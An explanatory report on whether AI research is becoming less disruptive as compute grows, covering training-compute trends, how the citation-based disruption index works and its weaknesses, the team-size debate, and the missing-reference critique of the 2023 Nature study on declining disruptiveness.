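# Measuring whether AI research is becoming less disruptive as compute grows

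## What is being asked, and what counts as a disruptive idea

In the study of science, research is called disruptive when it replaces the work it built on, so that later researchers use the new result instead of the old ones. Research that extends earlier work and keeps it in use is called consolidating. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who review the literature in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, regard both as essential and think a healthy field probably needs a balance of the two. Sociologists of science estimate that balance mostly from citations, and several groups have applied their methods to artificial intelligence.

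AI is an unusual case because its inputs have grown so fast. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) write in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that the field "has never had more researchers, papers, compute, or investment", and its working assumption is that discovery grows with each of these. Yet by some measures, new AI papers break with earlier work less often than they used to. Whether that is true, and whether growth in compute has anything to do with it, depends a good deal on what those measures count.

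### Training compute and its growth

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it outputs, until the outputs fit the training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many. Both figures come from *Training compute of frontier AI models* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI systems. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

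According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), the training compute of frontier language models, roughly the largest of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It has doubled every 5.2 months and grown about 10,000-fold over the whole period. The increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is smaller, about 1,700-fold, partly because GPT-3 was itself the largest model when it appeared. Before about 2010, training compute doubled only about every 20 months, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022).

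These numbers are estimates. If a developer publishes the model's architecture and the length of its training, anyone can count the operations directly. Otherwise the usual method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the fraction of that time they were busy. For example, a hypothetical run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 100 days at 30% use comes to about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips were busy 60% of the time, the total would double. For its 2022 study, Epoch AI often had to assume the busy fraction, and sometimes guessed the type of chip from the year of publication. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains that when developers disclose too little for either method, the institute may infer a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This would overstate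 the compute of any model whose scores came from better methods rather than more compute.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company's training takes. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even if outside estimates are too high, training compute has risen greatly since 2020, because a run just under 10²⁶ operations would still be about 300 times the size of GPT-3's. The rate of growth over the last year or two is less certain.

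McCandlish also credited much of the recent gain in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade came from scale. The two claims cover different years and may both be right. If most of the improvement comes from scale, a field can produce better models every year while its ideas change little, and a fall in disruptive papers would be no surprise and perhaps no great loss.

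Training compute also leaves out much of the research process. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, because researchers seldom report the compute used for failed attempts and for experiments, where people try out new ideas. Total spending gives a rough sense of what is missing, though it also includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Stanford HAI puts the growth of worldwide AI computing capacity at 3.3 times a year since 2022. The size of single training runs could therefore level off while the compute available for research kept rising, so researchers who relate disruption to "compute" have to specify which they mean.

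### How AI research gets published

Much AI research first appears as a preprint, a paper that its authors post online before any referee has approved it. The best-known preprint server, arXiv, received 2,980,812 submissions in all subjects between August 1991 and 12 March 2026, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page.

Machine learning papers are mostly peer reviewed at conferences, while other sciences rely on journals. The three major conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The first NeurIPS, in Denver in 1987, drew around 600 scientists, and its proceedings held 90 papers. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main track of the 2026 meeting, 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR.

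Several reviewers score each conference submission, and an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. In 2025 NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, about a quarter, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). It had 21,921 technical reviewers, roughly one per submission, so the average reviewer judged several papers. Many rejected papers stay online as preprints, other authors cite them, and some get into another conference the next year. Studies of accepted papers and studies of everything on a preprint server therefore cover different populations, and a trend in one may not appear in the other.

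Companies also keep some of their research to themselves. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable AI models for 2025, using criteria such as setting a new state of the art or drawing many citations. Companies alone produced 87 of them, and universities alone produced one. Developers released no training code for 80 of the 95, whereas in 2020 the numbers of models with and without open training code were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models.

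Even outsiders given access to a company may not be able to report what they saw. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Companies do sometimes publish internal data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a curve of how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training, in reply to a similar one from OpenAI, but noted that companies rarely share such data.

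When a company never describes a method publicly, there is no paper to cite, which is a serious problem for anyone counting disruptive papers. If companies have become more inclined to withhold specifically the ideas that would displace existing methods, the published literature will look more consolidating even if the ideas themselves are as radical as ever. Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how large this effect is.

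### What citations record

Nearly every scientific paper lists the earlier works it cites. A citation network represents each paper as a point and each citation as an arrow from the citing paper to the cited work. Almost all the arrows point backwards in time, because authors can cite only work that already exists. OpenAlex is a public database that holds such a network, and its December 2025 edition contains 463 million records. Lu and colleagues used this edition and kept only English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 with an abstract, which left 7.2 million.

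Suppose a paper on image recognition cites two older papers whose methods it improves. If later papers cite the new paper but not the older two, this suggests it has replaced them, and it counts as disruptive. If later papers cite it together with the older two, it counts as consolidating. The disruption index, also called the CD index or D index, scores these citation patterns from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive). Researchers normally count citations only within a fixed window, usually the first five years after publication, so a paper from 2024 will not have its full score until 2029.

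A disruptive idea changes how people work, while a disruptive paper is one that later authors cite without citing its sources. The two often go together, which is the reason to use the index. But authors also cite out of habit or courtesy, or because a reviewer asked them to, and they may drop an old reference because everyone knows the method by now. An idea can also be spread over a dozen papers and a software library, with no single paper responsible for the change.

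### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that AI research is becoming less disruptive may mean any of these:

- **A smaller share of papers is disruptive.** This is a ratio, and it can fall without any loss of disruptive work if consolidating papers multiply faster.
- **Fewer disruptive papers appear in total.** This is a count per year, whatever else the field publishes.
- **Papers are less novel.** Novelty is how unusual a paper's combination of earlier sources or concepts is. It is fixed on the day of publication, whereas disruption depends on what other people do afterwards. A paper that joins two remote subjects may be highly novel and change nothing.
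- **Each researcher produces less progress.** Economists call the quantity research productivity: the rate of progress divided by the research effort spent to get it. Progress needs its own yardstick here, such as algorithmic progress, and citations need not come into it.

For this reason, Wu and colleagues left studies of novelty and economic growth out of their inventory, treating them as related but separate subjects. The distinction is less careful in newspaper accounts and some of the scientific literature.

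A made-up example shows how much the claims can differ. A field has 100 researchers in its first year, who write one paper each. Ten years later it has 200, who write two each. Progress in this field means halving the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on some test.

| | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 |
| Papers | 100 | 400 |
| Disruptive papers | 10 | 20 |
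| Share of papers that are disruptive | 10% | 5% |
| Share of papers that combine topics nobody had combined before | 50% | 50% |
| Halvings of the compute needed, in that year | 1 | 2 |
| Halvings per 100 researchers | 1 | 1 |

The share of disruptive papers has fallen by half, even though the field produces twice as many of them as before, its typical paper is as novel as ever, and each researcher contributes as much progress. The share fell because people publish more, and the extra papers mostly consolidate earlier work. If the later year had brought one halving instead of two, research productivity would have dropped by half, but every citation figure in the table would have stayed the same.

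### Why forecasters care

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research, and Anthropic proposes, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to track how much of the work AI now performs. Forecasters want to know whether this could become an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability as AI systems keep improving AI. The answer depends partly on how quickly good ideas get harder to find, so research productivity is a direct input to their calculations. The role of compute is also disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers methods that help only in very large training runs, which would limit what AI researchers could achieve through better methods alone. Davidson thinks such methods weaken the case for an explosion, though probably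 not by much, and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

A falling share of disruptive papers is harder for forecasters to use. It might mean that ideas are running out, in which case they should expect AI systems doing research to face the same limit. It might only reflect growth in the number of minor papers, in which case forecasters could learn almost nothing from it. The effect of AI systems on progress also depends on which kind of work they turn out to be good at. If they mainly extend existing methods, they could still speed up progress a great deal, provided that most progress comes from such extensions. If most progress comes from occasional breaks with the past, a million such systems would help much less than their number suggests.

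## How the disruption index is calculated and what it captures

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017 to distinguish patents that disrupt existing technology from those that consolidate it. Two years later, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to scientific papers and reported that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it.

To score a paper, a program collects every later paper that cites either the paper itself or something in its reference list, and sorts them into three groups:

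- n_f papers cite the new paper and none of its references.
- n_b papers cite both the new paper and at least one of its references.
- n_r papers cite at least one of its references but not the new paper.

The disruption index is then

D = (n_f − n_b) / (n_f + n_b + n_r)

The score is 1 if every later paper cites the new paper but none of its references, and −1 if every later paper cites both. The n_r papers appear only in the denominator, so they pull the score towards zero. A database entry that lists no references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because its n_b and n_r are always zero.

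Over a five-year citation window, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. It replaced Linus Pauling's triple-helix model, which later biologists had little reason to cite. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper scores −0.22. It used established theorems to build a method for calculating electronic structure, and later authors kept citing those theorems. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a negative score does not mean a paper is minor.

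A paper's score depends on how many years of citations are counted. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) gives Watson and Crick's paper a score of 0.96 using all citations to date, although its database differs from the one behind the 0.62. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) scored about six million papers five and ten years after publication, and more than 60% had a higher score at ten years (with ties counting as half). Lin and colleagues recommend against five-year windows because disruptive papers tend to win recognition slowly. But in December 2026, a ten-year window covers papers only up to 2016, which excludes all AI research since the 2017 introduction of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

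### What one popular reference does to a score

Suppose a paper introduces a new method for training image models and has nine references. Over the next five years, 60 papers cite it but none of its references, 20 cite it together with all nine references, and 20 cite the nine references but not the new paper. Its disruption index is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 20) = 0.40, which few papers reach.

Now suppose that the team also used a popular optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and cited the paper that introduced it. Of the 60 papers that cited only the new paper, 40 used the same optimiser and also cite the optimiser paper, as do 900 papers unrelated to the new method. The 40 papers move from n_f to n_b, the 900 join n_r, and the score becomes (20 − 60) / (20 + 60 + 920) = −0.04. The new paper now counts as slightly consolidating, even though the method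 and its effect on the field are the same.

The two groups lower the score in different ways. Including the 900 papers but not the 40 would give a score of 0.04, which is positive but close to zero, while including the 40 but not the 900 would give −0.40.

Most machine learning researchers cite a small set of shared tools by convention, including optimisers, standard network designs, software libraries and datasets. A paper's score therefore depends partly on whether its authors cite the tools they used. Average scores will fall if this habit spreads and rise if it fades, even if the ideas are no more or less disruptive. In *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, Leibel, Tekles and colleagues (2026) describe a case study in which a single highly cited reference had this effect, and warn that researchers could raise their own scores by leaving out important sources.

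Several variants of the index try to deal with such problems. Zhou and colleagues compare eight versions, one of which simply excludes self-citations. Five of them give these scores for the invented paper:

| Version | Change to the formula | Without the optimiser | With the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard index | None | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Standard index without n_r | Drops n_r from the denominator | 0.50 | −0.50 |
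| DI5 | Counts a paper in n_b only if it cites at least five of the references | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| ND | Drops n_b from the numerator and divides n_r by the number of references | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| One-reference index (1D) | Scores the paper against each reference separately, then averages | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The one-reference index is the only one that barely changes, because the optimiser is now one of ten references and adds a zero to the average. This index also has a weakness, which emerged in the dispute over team size.

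### Displacing the most-cited reference

Some algebra shows why a single reference can matter so much. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n_f + n_b gives

D = d / (1 + n_r / (n_f + n_b)), where d = (n_f − n_b) / (n_f + n_b)

The term d depends only on papers that cite the new one. In the invented example, adding the optimiser paper to the reference list changes d from 0.5 to −0.5 and raises the divisor from 1.25 to 12.5.

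Lin and colleagues then approximate n_r by the total number of citations to the references. Citations are very unequally distributed. In a sample of 1,000 papers, the most-cited reference received, on average, 40% of the citations to the whole list. So they reduce the formula to D ≈ d / (1 + b), where b is the number of citations to the most-cited reference divided by the number of citations to the paper itself. This is rough, since their own derivation implies multiplying b by about 2.5, which the final version omits. Still, the median b in their data is 119, so the typical score is very close to zero whatever the value of d. Only about 1% of papers have more citations than their most-cited reference.

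On this reading, a high score means that a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, and Lin and colleagues suggest "Displacement Index" as a more accurate name. Their examples fit well. The most-cited reference in Watson and Crick's paper is Pauling and Corey's rival model of DNA, and the most-cited reference in Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, which scores 0.71, is Kurt Gödel's paper on incompleteness. Among the 49,077 highly cited and highly disruptive papers they examined, 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, against 1.4% expected by chance. Almost any set of papers would exceed that baseline, because it assumes that papers draw their references from all 292 fields at random.

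Lin and colleagues also say their result answers the concern that growing reference lists, one part of citation inflation, lower the index. They argue that the popularity of the top reference matters, not the number of references. The invented paper supports this, since its list grew only from nine references to ten. But a longer list is more likely to include a very popular work, so the two explanations are harder to separate than Lin and colleagues suggest.

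The most-cited reference in an AI paper is often a tool. The hypothetical paper scored −0.04 mainly because it did not displace an optimiser that it was never meant to replace.

### Scores of well-known AI papers

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, give a score of 0.46 to "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Its most-cited reference is the 1997 paper on long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time. Transformers largely replaced recurrent networks in language processing, so the score is consistent with the history. The study's text gives the Transformer paper 80,575 citations and the LSTM paper 56,144, but its table swaps the two numbers. The table must be wrong, because with its numbers the Transformer paper could score at most 56,144 / (56,144 + 80,575) = 0.41, even if no later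 paper had cited both.

Other landmark papers score close to zero. Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, report +0.10 for the paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio that introduced attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, and −0.06 for BERT, a language model from Google. They could not score the Transformer paper because its entry in the OpenAlex database is fragmented.

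They also tested whether the index would have revealed the change from recurrent networks to Transformers. Among language-processing preprints, the share of recurrent models peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while the share of Transformers rose from zero to 47%. Few cases of displacement in AI are clearer, yet the average score of 3,967 papers from the period stayed near zero throughout on all three versions of the index. This is probably partly because most of these papers used the new design rather than proposing it, and an average over thousands of papers hides the few that introduced it.

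*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) uses the Transformer paper to explain another problem with the index. The Transformer paper cites both the attention paper and the LSTM paper, and the attention paper also cites the LSTM paper. The Transformer paper therefore counts toward n_b for the attention paper and lowers its score, even though it adopted that paper's central idea. It counts toward n_f for the LSTM paper and raises that paper's score, even though it replaced the LSTM method.

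Tools score well on this measure. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) ranks AI conference papers by disruption. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular optimiser, is first, the Transformer paper is third, and the paper on PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, is fifth. People who train a model with Adam cite the Adam paper but rarely the optimisers that came before it, so its n_f is very large. The same citations increase n_r for every paper that lists Adam as a reference. A popular tool can therefore have a very high score while lowering the scores of the papers that use it.

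### Disruption and novelty

Li and colleagues used 41 million papers to test the common expectation that novel papers are also disruptive. They measured novelty by atypicality. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, this measure compares how often papers cite the two together with how often they would if references were assigned at random. A paper counts as novel if its rarest pairs are cited together much less often than chance would predict.

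More novel papers tended to have lower disruption scores. This held across all broad research domains, periods and team sizes. Li and colleagues explain it with the example of a microwave oven combined with a television, which would be new but wouldn't replace either appliance. To displace an idea, a paper has to do the same job better, which usually means staying on the same topic. Turing's paper had only seven references, all to mainstream works in logic and mathematics, and counts as conventional on this measure of novelty.

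Disruption and novelty have also moved in different directions. Between 1965 and 2020, the number of papers scoring above 0.3 on the disruption index, roughly the top 1%, stayed about constant while the total number of papers grew rapidly, so their share fell. The number of highly novel papers grew faster than the total, so their share rose. In these data, inferring from the fall in disruption that scientists had become less original would therefore get the trend in novelty wrong.

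It is less certain that novelty makes a paper less disruptive. Li and colleagues tried to show that it does by comparing 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the journal article that followed. When the later version was more novel, it was also less disruptive. But authors often make a paper more novel in this sense by adding references, and the optimiser example shows that an added reference can lower the score even if the idea stays the same. In one of their pairs, the number of references grew from 11 to 47. A second measure of novelty, based on how widely a paper's references range across fields, partly addresses this objection. Leibel and colleagues, however, point to two earlier large studies that used both atypicality and the disruption index and got similar results from each.

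Atypicality also works badly for AI. Li and colleagues gave the Transformer paper no novelty score, because it mostly cites conference proceedings and the measure relies on journals. Most machine learning papers would have the same problem.

### The dispute over team size

A 2019 study found that large teams are less disruptive, and Liang and colleagues report that AI teams have grown steadily since 2005. If team size itself lowers disruption, a field could become less disruptive just because its papers have more authors.

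Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli were the first to challenge the finding. After adjusting for the length of reference lists and other factors, they found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. In their 2025 paper, Lin and colleagues ran the same model on 1.7 million papers and traced the difference to the citation window. Larger teams scored higher with a five-year window and lower with long ones, and the effect reversed at about ten years. Each window in this test used papers from a different publication year, so the comparison mixes the effect of window length with that of publication year, although Lin and colleagues say the result holds after adjusting for this.

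Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, tested whether the length of reference lists explains why larger teams score as less disruptive. Larger teams cite more references, and the standard index falls steeply as lists grow to about 30 references, then levels off near zero. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors, then recalculated the scores. The relationship reversed, and larger teams scored as more disruptive with every citation window from 2 to 30 years. Huang and Xie do not call this a causal result, because deleting references also changes which earlier works a paper appears to build on.

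They then proposed the one-reference index from the table above. On this measure, the average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it rises in all four broad domains they studied.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*; Wu was also the first author of the 2019 study. Their main example is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper in which Davis and colleagues produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of very cold matter, in sodium atoms. Another group had just done it in rubidium, and the sodium paper extended that result. The standard index gives the sodium paper −0.55 and the one-reference index gives it +0.61. Scored only against the rubidium paper, it gets −0.59. Scored only against an obscure paper on an optical trap, it gets +0.96. The one-reference index gives these two scores equal weight in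 its average.

This problem is general because a paper's score against a single reference can be negative only if more than half of the papers citing it also cite that reference. If a paper has 80 citations, a reference with fewer than 40 cannot produce a negative score, however closely the paper follows it. Most reference lists contain many rarely cited works, which push the average up. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the standard index, 106 had positive scores on the one-reference index.

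Huang and Xie had also defined a version that weights each reference by its citation count, though their results use the unweighted one. Weighting would answer much of this objection. For the sodium paper, the reply gives scores and approximate citation counts for four references, and their weighted average is about −0.3.

On team size, the reply compares papers with equally long reference lists, of 20, 30 or 40 works. Teams were still more likely than single authors to score in the bottom 5%, which contains the strongly consolidating papers. This conflicts with Huang and Xie less directly than it seems to, because they measured averages, and a group can have both more papers at the consolidating extreme and a higher average. Lists of 20 to 40 are also close to the range where, by Huang and Xie's account, the standard index has nearly stopped responding to length. In the data of Zhou and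 colleagues, scores on the standard index fall as reference lists lengthen, and scores on the one-reference index rise even more strongly, so neither index is a neutral measure of the effect of team size.

### Whether the index measures innovation

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, think such repairs don't address the underlying problem. They were responding to a study in *Science* that used the index to argue that older scientists do less disruptive work. Nobody has an accepted theory of why researchers cite one paper rather than another. When later authors cite a paper without its references, this demonstrates only a change in bibliographies. Calling that change disruption requires an assumption about what citations mean, and Larrègue and Gingras think nobody has justified it.

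A paper with three citations scores (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33 if two of the citing papers don't cite its references, one does, and no other paper cites them. This is above the 0.3 threshold that Li and colleagues set for highly disruptive work, though nobody would call such a paper a breakthrough. The score depends on the references having no other citations, so obscure papers with obscure references are the most likely to reach it. Some researchers exclude papers with few citations, which deals with this case.

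Using data from the *Science* study, Larrègue and Gingras found that Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero, compared with 34.3% for India and 26.9% for China. The ten countries with the highest shares produced an average of 1,836 papers each, compared with 27,196 for the ten with the lowest. They suspect that the index reflects the referencing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of international references by local ones. The correlation between a country's output and its share is weak (−0.21), and counting every score above zero treats 0.001 the same as 0.9. Still, if citing habits can put Iraq and Nigeria at the top, they can also produce a trend over time in a field whose membership has changed as much as AI's.

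Defenders of the index reply with evidence that it agrees with experts. Lin and colleagues describe a survey in which 20 scholars from several countries nominated disruptive and consolidating papers, 190 in all. The papers nominated as disruptive scored 0.21 on average, and those nominated as consolidating scored −0.011. A randomly chosen paper from the disruptive group outscores one from the consolidating group 83% of the time. The survey was small, and the scholars received definitions and an example of each type beforehand.

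Prize-winning papers allow a larger test. The statistic is again the probability that a randomly chosen prize-winning paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Huang and Xie compared the standard and one-reference indices on six sets of recognised papers. Zhou and colleagues used five of these sets with 10.7 million papers from a different database, and added plain citation counts to the comparison.

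| Recognised papers | Standard index (Huang and Xie) | One-reference index (Huang and Xie) | Standard index (Zhou and colleagues) | One-reference index (Zhou and colleagues) | Citation count (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 0.55 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
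| Nobel Prize | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| *Physical Review* Milestones | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

In both studies, the standard index ranks the recognised paper below the ordinary one about three times out of four for the Breakthroughs of the Year. For the Test of Time awards, which honour computer science papers of lasting influence, it is barely better than chance. The one-reference index does much better, but citation counts perform better still in every set Zhou and colleagues tested.

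They therefore tested whether a disruption index adds anything beyond the citation count. None of the eight versions passed both main tests, which were to beat chance on every set and to improve on the citation count by at least 1%. Adding the one-reference index did not improve the results for four of the five sets and improved the fifth by less than half a percentage point. The standard index helped for the Turing Award, raising the score from 0.83 to 0.85, but this result is based on only 35 papers. The one-reference index also rated review articles as more disruptive than original research, which is odd because reviews mostly summarise earlier work.

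These tests do not settle the argument, because prizes go to important papers whether or not they displace anything. Lin and colleagues show, in their reply to Huang and Xie, that Nobel-winning papers are common at both ends of the standard index and rare in the middle. When they used the absolute value of the score, its success at identifying Nobel papers rose from 0.78 to 0.89. If an index separates disruptive from consolidating work, ranking papers by it should be a poor way to find prize-winners of both types. The one-reference index may do well on these tests because it gives high scores to almost any paper with many more citations than its references have.

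A fairer test would need papers that experts had judged disruptive without relying on citations. Leibel and colleagues came closer with a survey in which researchers assessed their own papers. Neither the standard index nor DI5 matched the researchers' views of which papers were groundbreaking, though researchers are not impartial about their own work. Leibel and colleagues also cite an analysis of 335 *Science* breakthrough papers, in which 77% answered a known question in line with existing theory and only 11% went against the earlier literature. If that is typical, even a perfect measure of displacement would miss most breakthroughs.

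## All of science, 1945 to 2010: the reported decline and the missing references

In January 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology as a whole had become much less disruptive. They calculated the disruption index, with a five-year citation window, for 45 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, more than 300 news outlets covered the result, and it reached congressional hearings and White House speeches. In August 2026, *Nature* published a critique that attributes most of the decline to missing data.

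### The decline as first reported

The main results cover about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010, drawn from Web of Science, a subscription database of research publications. Another 20 million papers from four other collections served as a check. The average score fell in every field, and the table gives the smallest and largest percentage declines for papers and for patents.

| Field | Period | Average at the start | Average at the end | Decline |
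|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science papers | 1945–2010 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Physical science papers | 1945–2010 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Computer and communications patents | 1980–2010 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Drug and medical patents | 1980–2010 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Most of the fall in disruptiveness came early. For patents, the decline levelled off between 2000 and 2005. After about 1980, disruptiveness declined only modestly for papers in the life and physical sciences, but kept falling for papers in social science and technology, which includes computer science. The trend also held for papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* and for Nobel-winning work, so a growing number of weak papers could not explain it.

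The three researchers looked for the same trend in the words that authors used. They divided the number of different words in each year's titles by the total number of words. For papers, this ratio fell by between 76.5% (social sciences) and 88% (technology). Titles also became more likely to repeat word combinations from earlier titles. The most common verbs changed from "produce", "form" and "measure" to "improve", "enhance" and "use".

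These checks don't depend on citation records, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The ratio of distinct words to total words falls as the amount of text grows, because common words repeat, so the growth of the literature would have lowered it anyway. Unusual word combinations are a sign of novelty rather than disruption. The 2023 study also found fewer unusual combinations of cited works, but Li and colleagues used a similar measure and found that the share of highly novel papers has risen since 1965.

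The number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed nearly constant over this period, although the fields that produced them changed. The reported decline is therefore in the average score and the share of disruptive work.

The three researchers doubted that scientists had used up the easy discoveries, because different fields would be unlikely to run out at similar rates. They pointed instead to a narrowing use of earlier knowledge. Over time, scientists cited a less varied set of works, cited themselves more, and cited older publications. But a fault common to the databases would also produce a similar decline in every field.

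### How an empty reference list earns the maximum score

Vincent Holst, a doctoral student at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, tried to reproduce the study with open data soon after it appeared. He found a large group of papers with a score of exactly 1 that was missing from the charts in *Nature* (Tekreeti 2026, *A hidden peak behind the decline in scientific disruption*).

The disruption index gives a paper with no recorded references the highest possible score, 1, if anyone cites it within five years. If nobody does, the formula divides zero by zero and the paper has no score. A cited paper can therefore look as disruptive as possible just because its reference list is missing from the database.

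It takes few such records to move an average, because most other papers score close to zero. Suppose that 10% of early records and 1% of late ones lack references, and that all the others score 0.02:

- Early average: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118
- Late average: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.030

The average falls by three-quarters only because the database has improved. No paper with a proper reference list has become any less disruptive.

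Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the missing group to a bug in seaborn, a popular software library for drawing charts. A histogram sorts scores into bins and shows how many fall in each. When a user set the bin width, seaborn 0.11.2 calculated the bin edges by adding equal steps, and a tiny rounding error could put the last edge just below 1. The histogram then left out papers that scored exactly 1, without warning. Seaborn's developers have since fixed the bug.

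The bug affected only the charts, so the averages still included the 972,161 Web of Science papers (4.3% of the total) and 142,362 patents (4.9%) that the charts left out. Readers could not see from the charts that almost a million papers shared the highest possible score.

According to Tekreeti, removing these papers cuts the Web of Science decline between 1945 and 2010 by 93%. They make up only 4.3% of the records, but they are concentrated in the early years, when the database held far fewer papers. About a third of the 1945 physics and chemistry papers must have scored 1 to produce the reported average of 0.36, if the others averaged close to zero.

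The 93% is an upper estimate for the effect of missing references. The 2023 team's public Web of Science scores did not include reference counts, so Holst and colleagues dropped every paper that scored 1, including any that did list references. They could tell which papers lacked references in SciSciNet, an open database with 39.9 million papers from the period. There, 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references, and dropping only those removed the decline just as well. Among patents scoring 1, 78% had no recorded references, and dropping those reduced the decline substantially but did not remove it.

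Holst and colleagues then checked whether these papers had no references. They randomly sampled records with a score of 1 and an empty reference list until they had 100 papers whose full text they could open, and did the same for patents. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Of the seven papers without any, four belonged to lists of abstracts, and the others were a conference paper, a technical report and a news article. None of the seven looks like a pioneering work with no predecessors.

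The 2023 study had tried to rule out changes in citation habits with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of publication year while holding other factors constant. The model included the number of references but assumed that each extra reference changes the score by the same amount, so it could not represent the jump to exactly 1 at zero references. Holst and colleagues added a yes-or-no variable for an empty reference list. In SciSciNet, this raised the share of the variation in scores that the model explained from 15% to 95%, which means that almost all the differences between papers' scores in that database are explained by whether it recorded any references for them.

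### The same test on computer science

Holst and colleagues repeated the analysis on DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, using 1,683,086 papers from 1970 to 2010. Of these, 182,398 (10.8%) scored 1, more than double the share in Web of Science, and 85% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. The average score in DBLP declines over time, as in the other sources, but the decline disappears when the papers scoring 1 are removed. Removing only the papers without references has a similar effect.

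This part of the dispute bears most directly on AI. A researcher who takes computer science papers from a bibliography and plots their average disruption index will probably see a decline even if only the completeness of the records has changed. The test covers only the years up to 2010, so it does not show how complete the records of recent AI papers are.

### The reply

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, acknowledge the charting fault but say it affected only two panels of one figure. They say they kept works without references on purpose, because some pioneering work has no predecessors to cite. Their examples include the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement, Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography, and several founding patents of biotechnology. These are real cases, but the sample of 100 papers suggests they are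 rare among records with empty reference lists.

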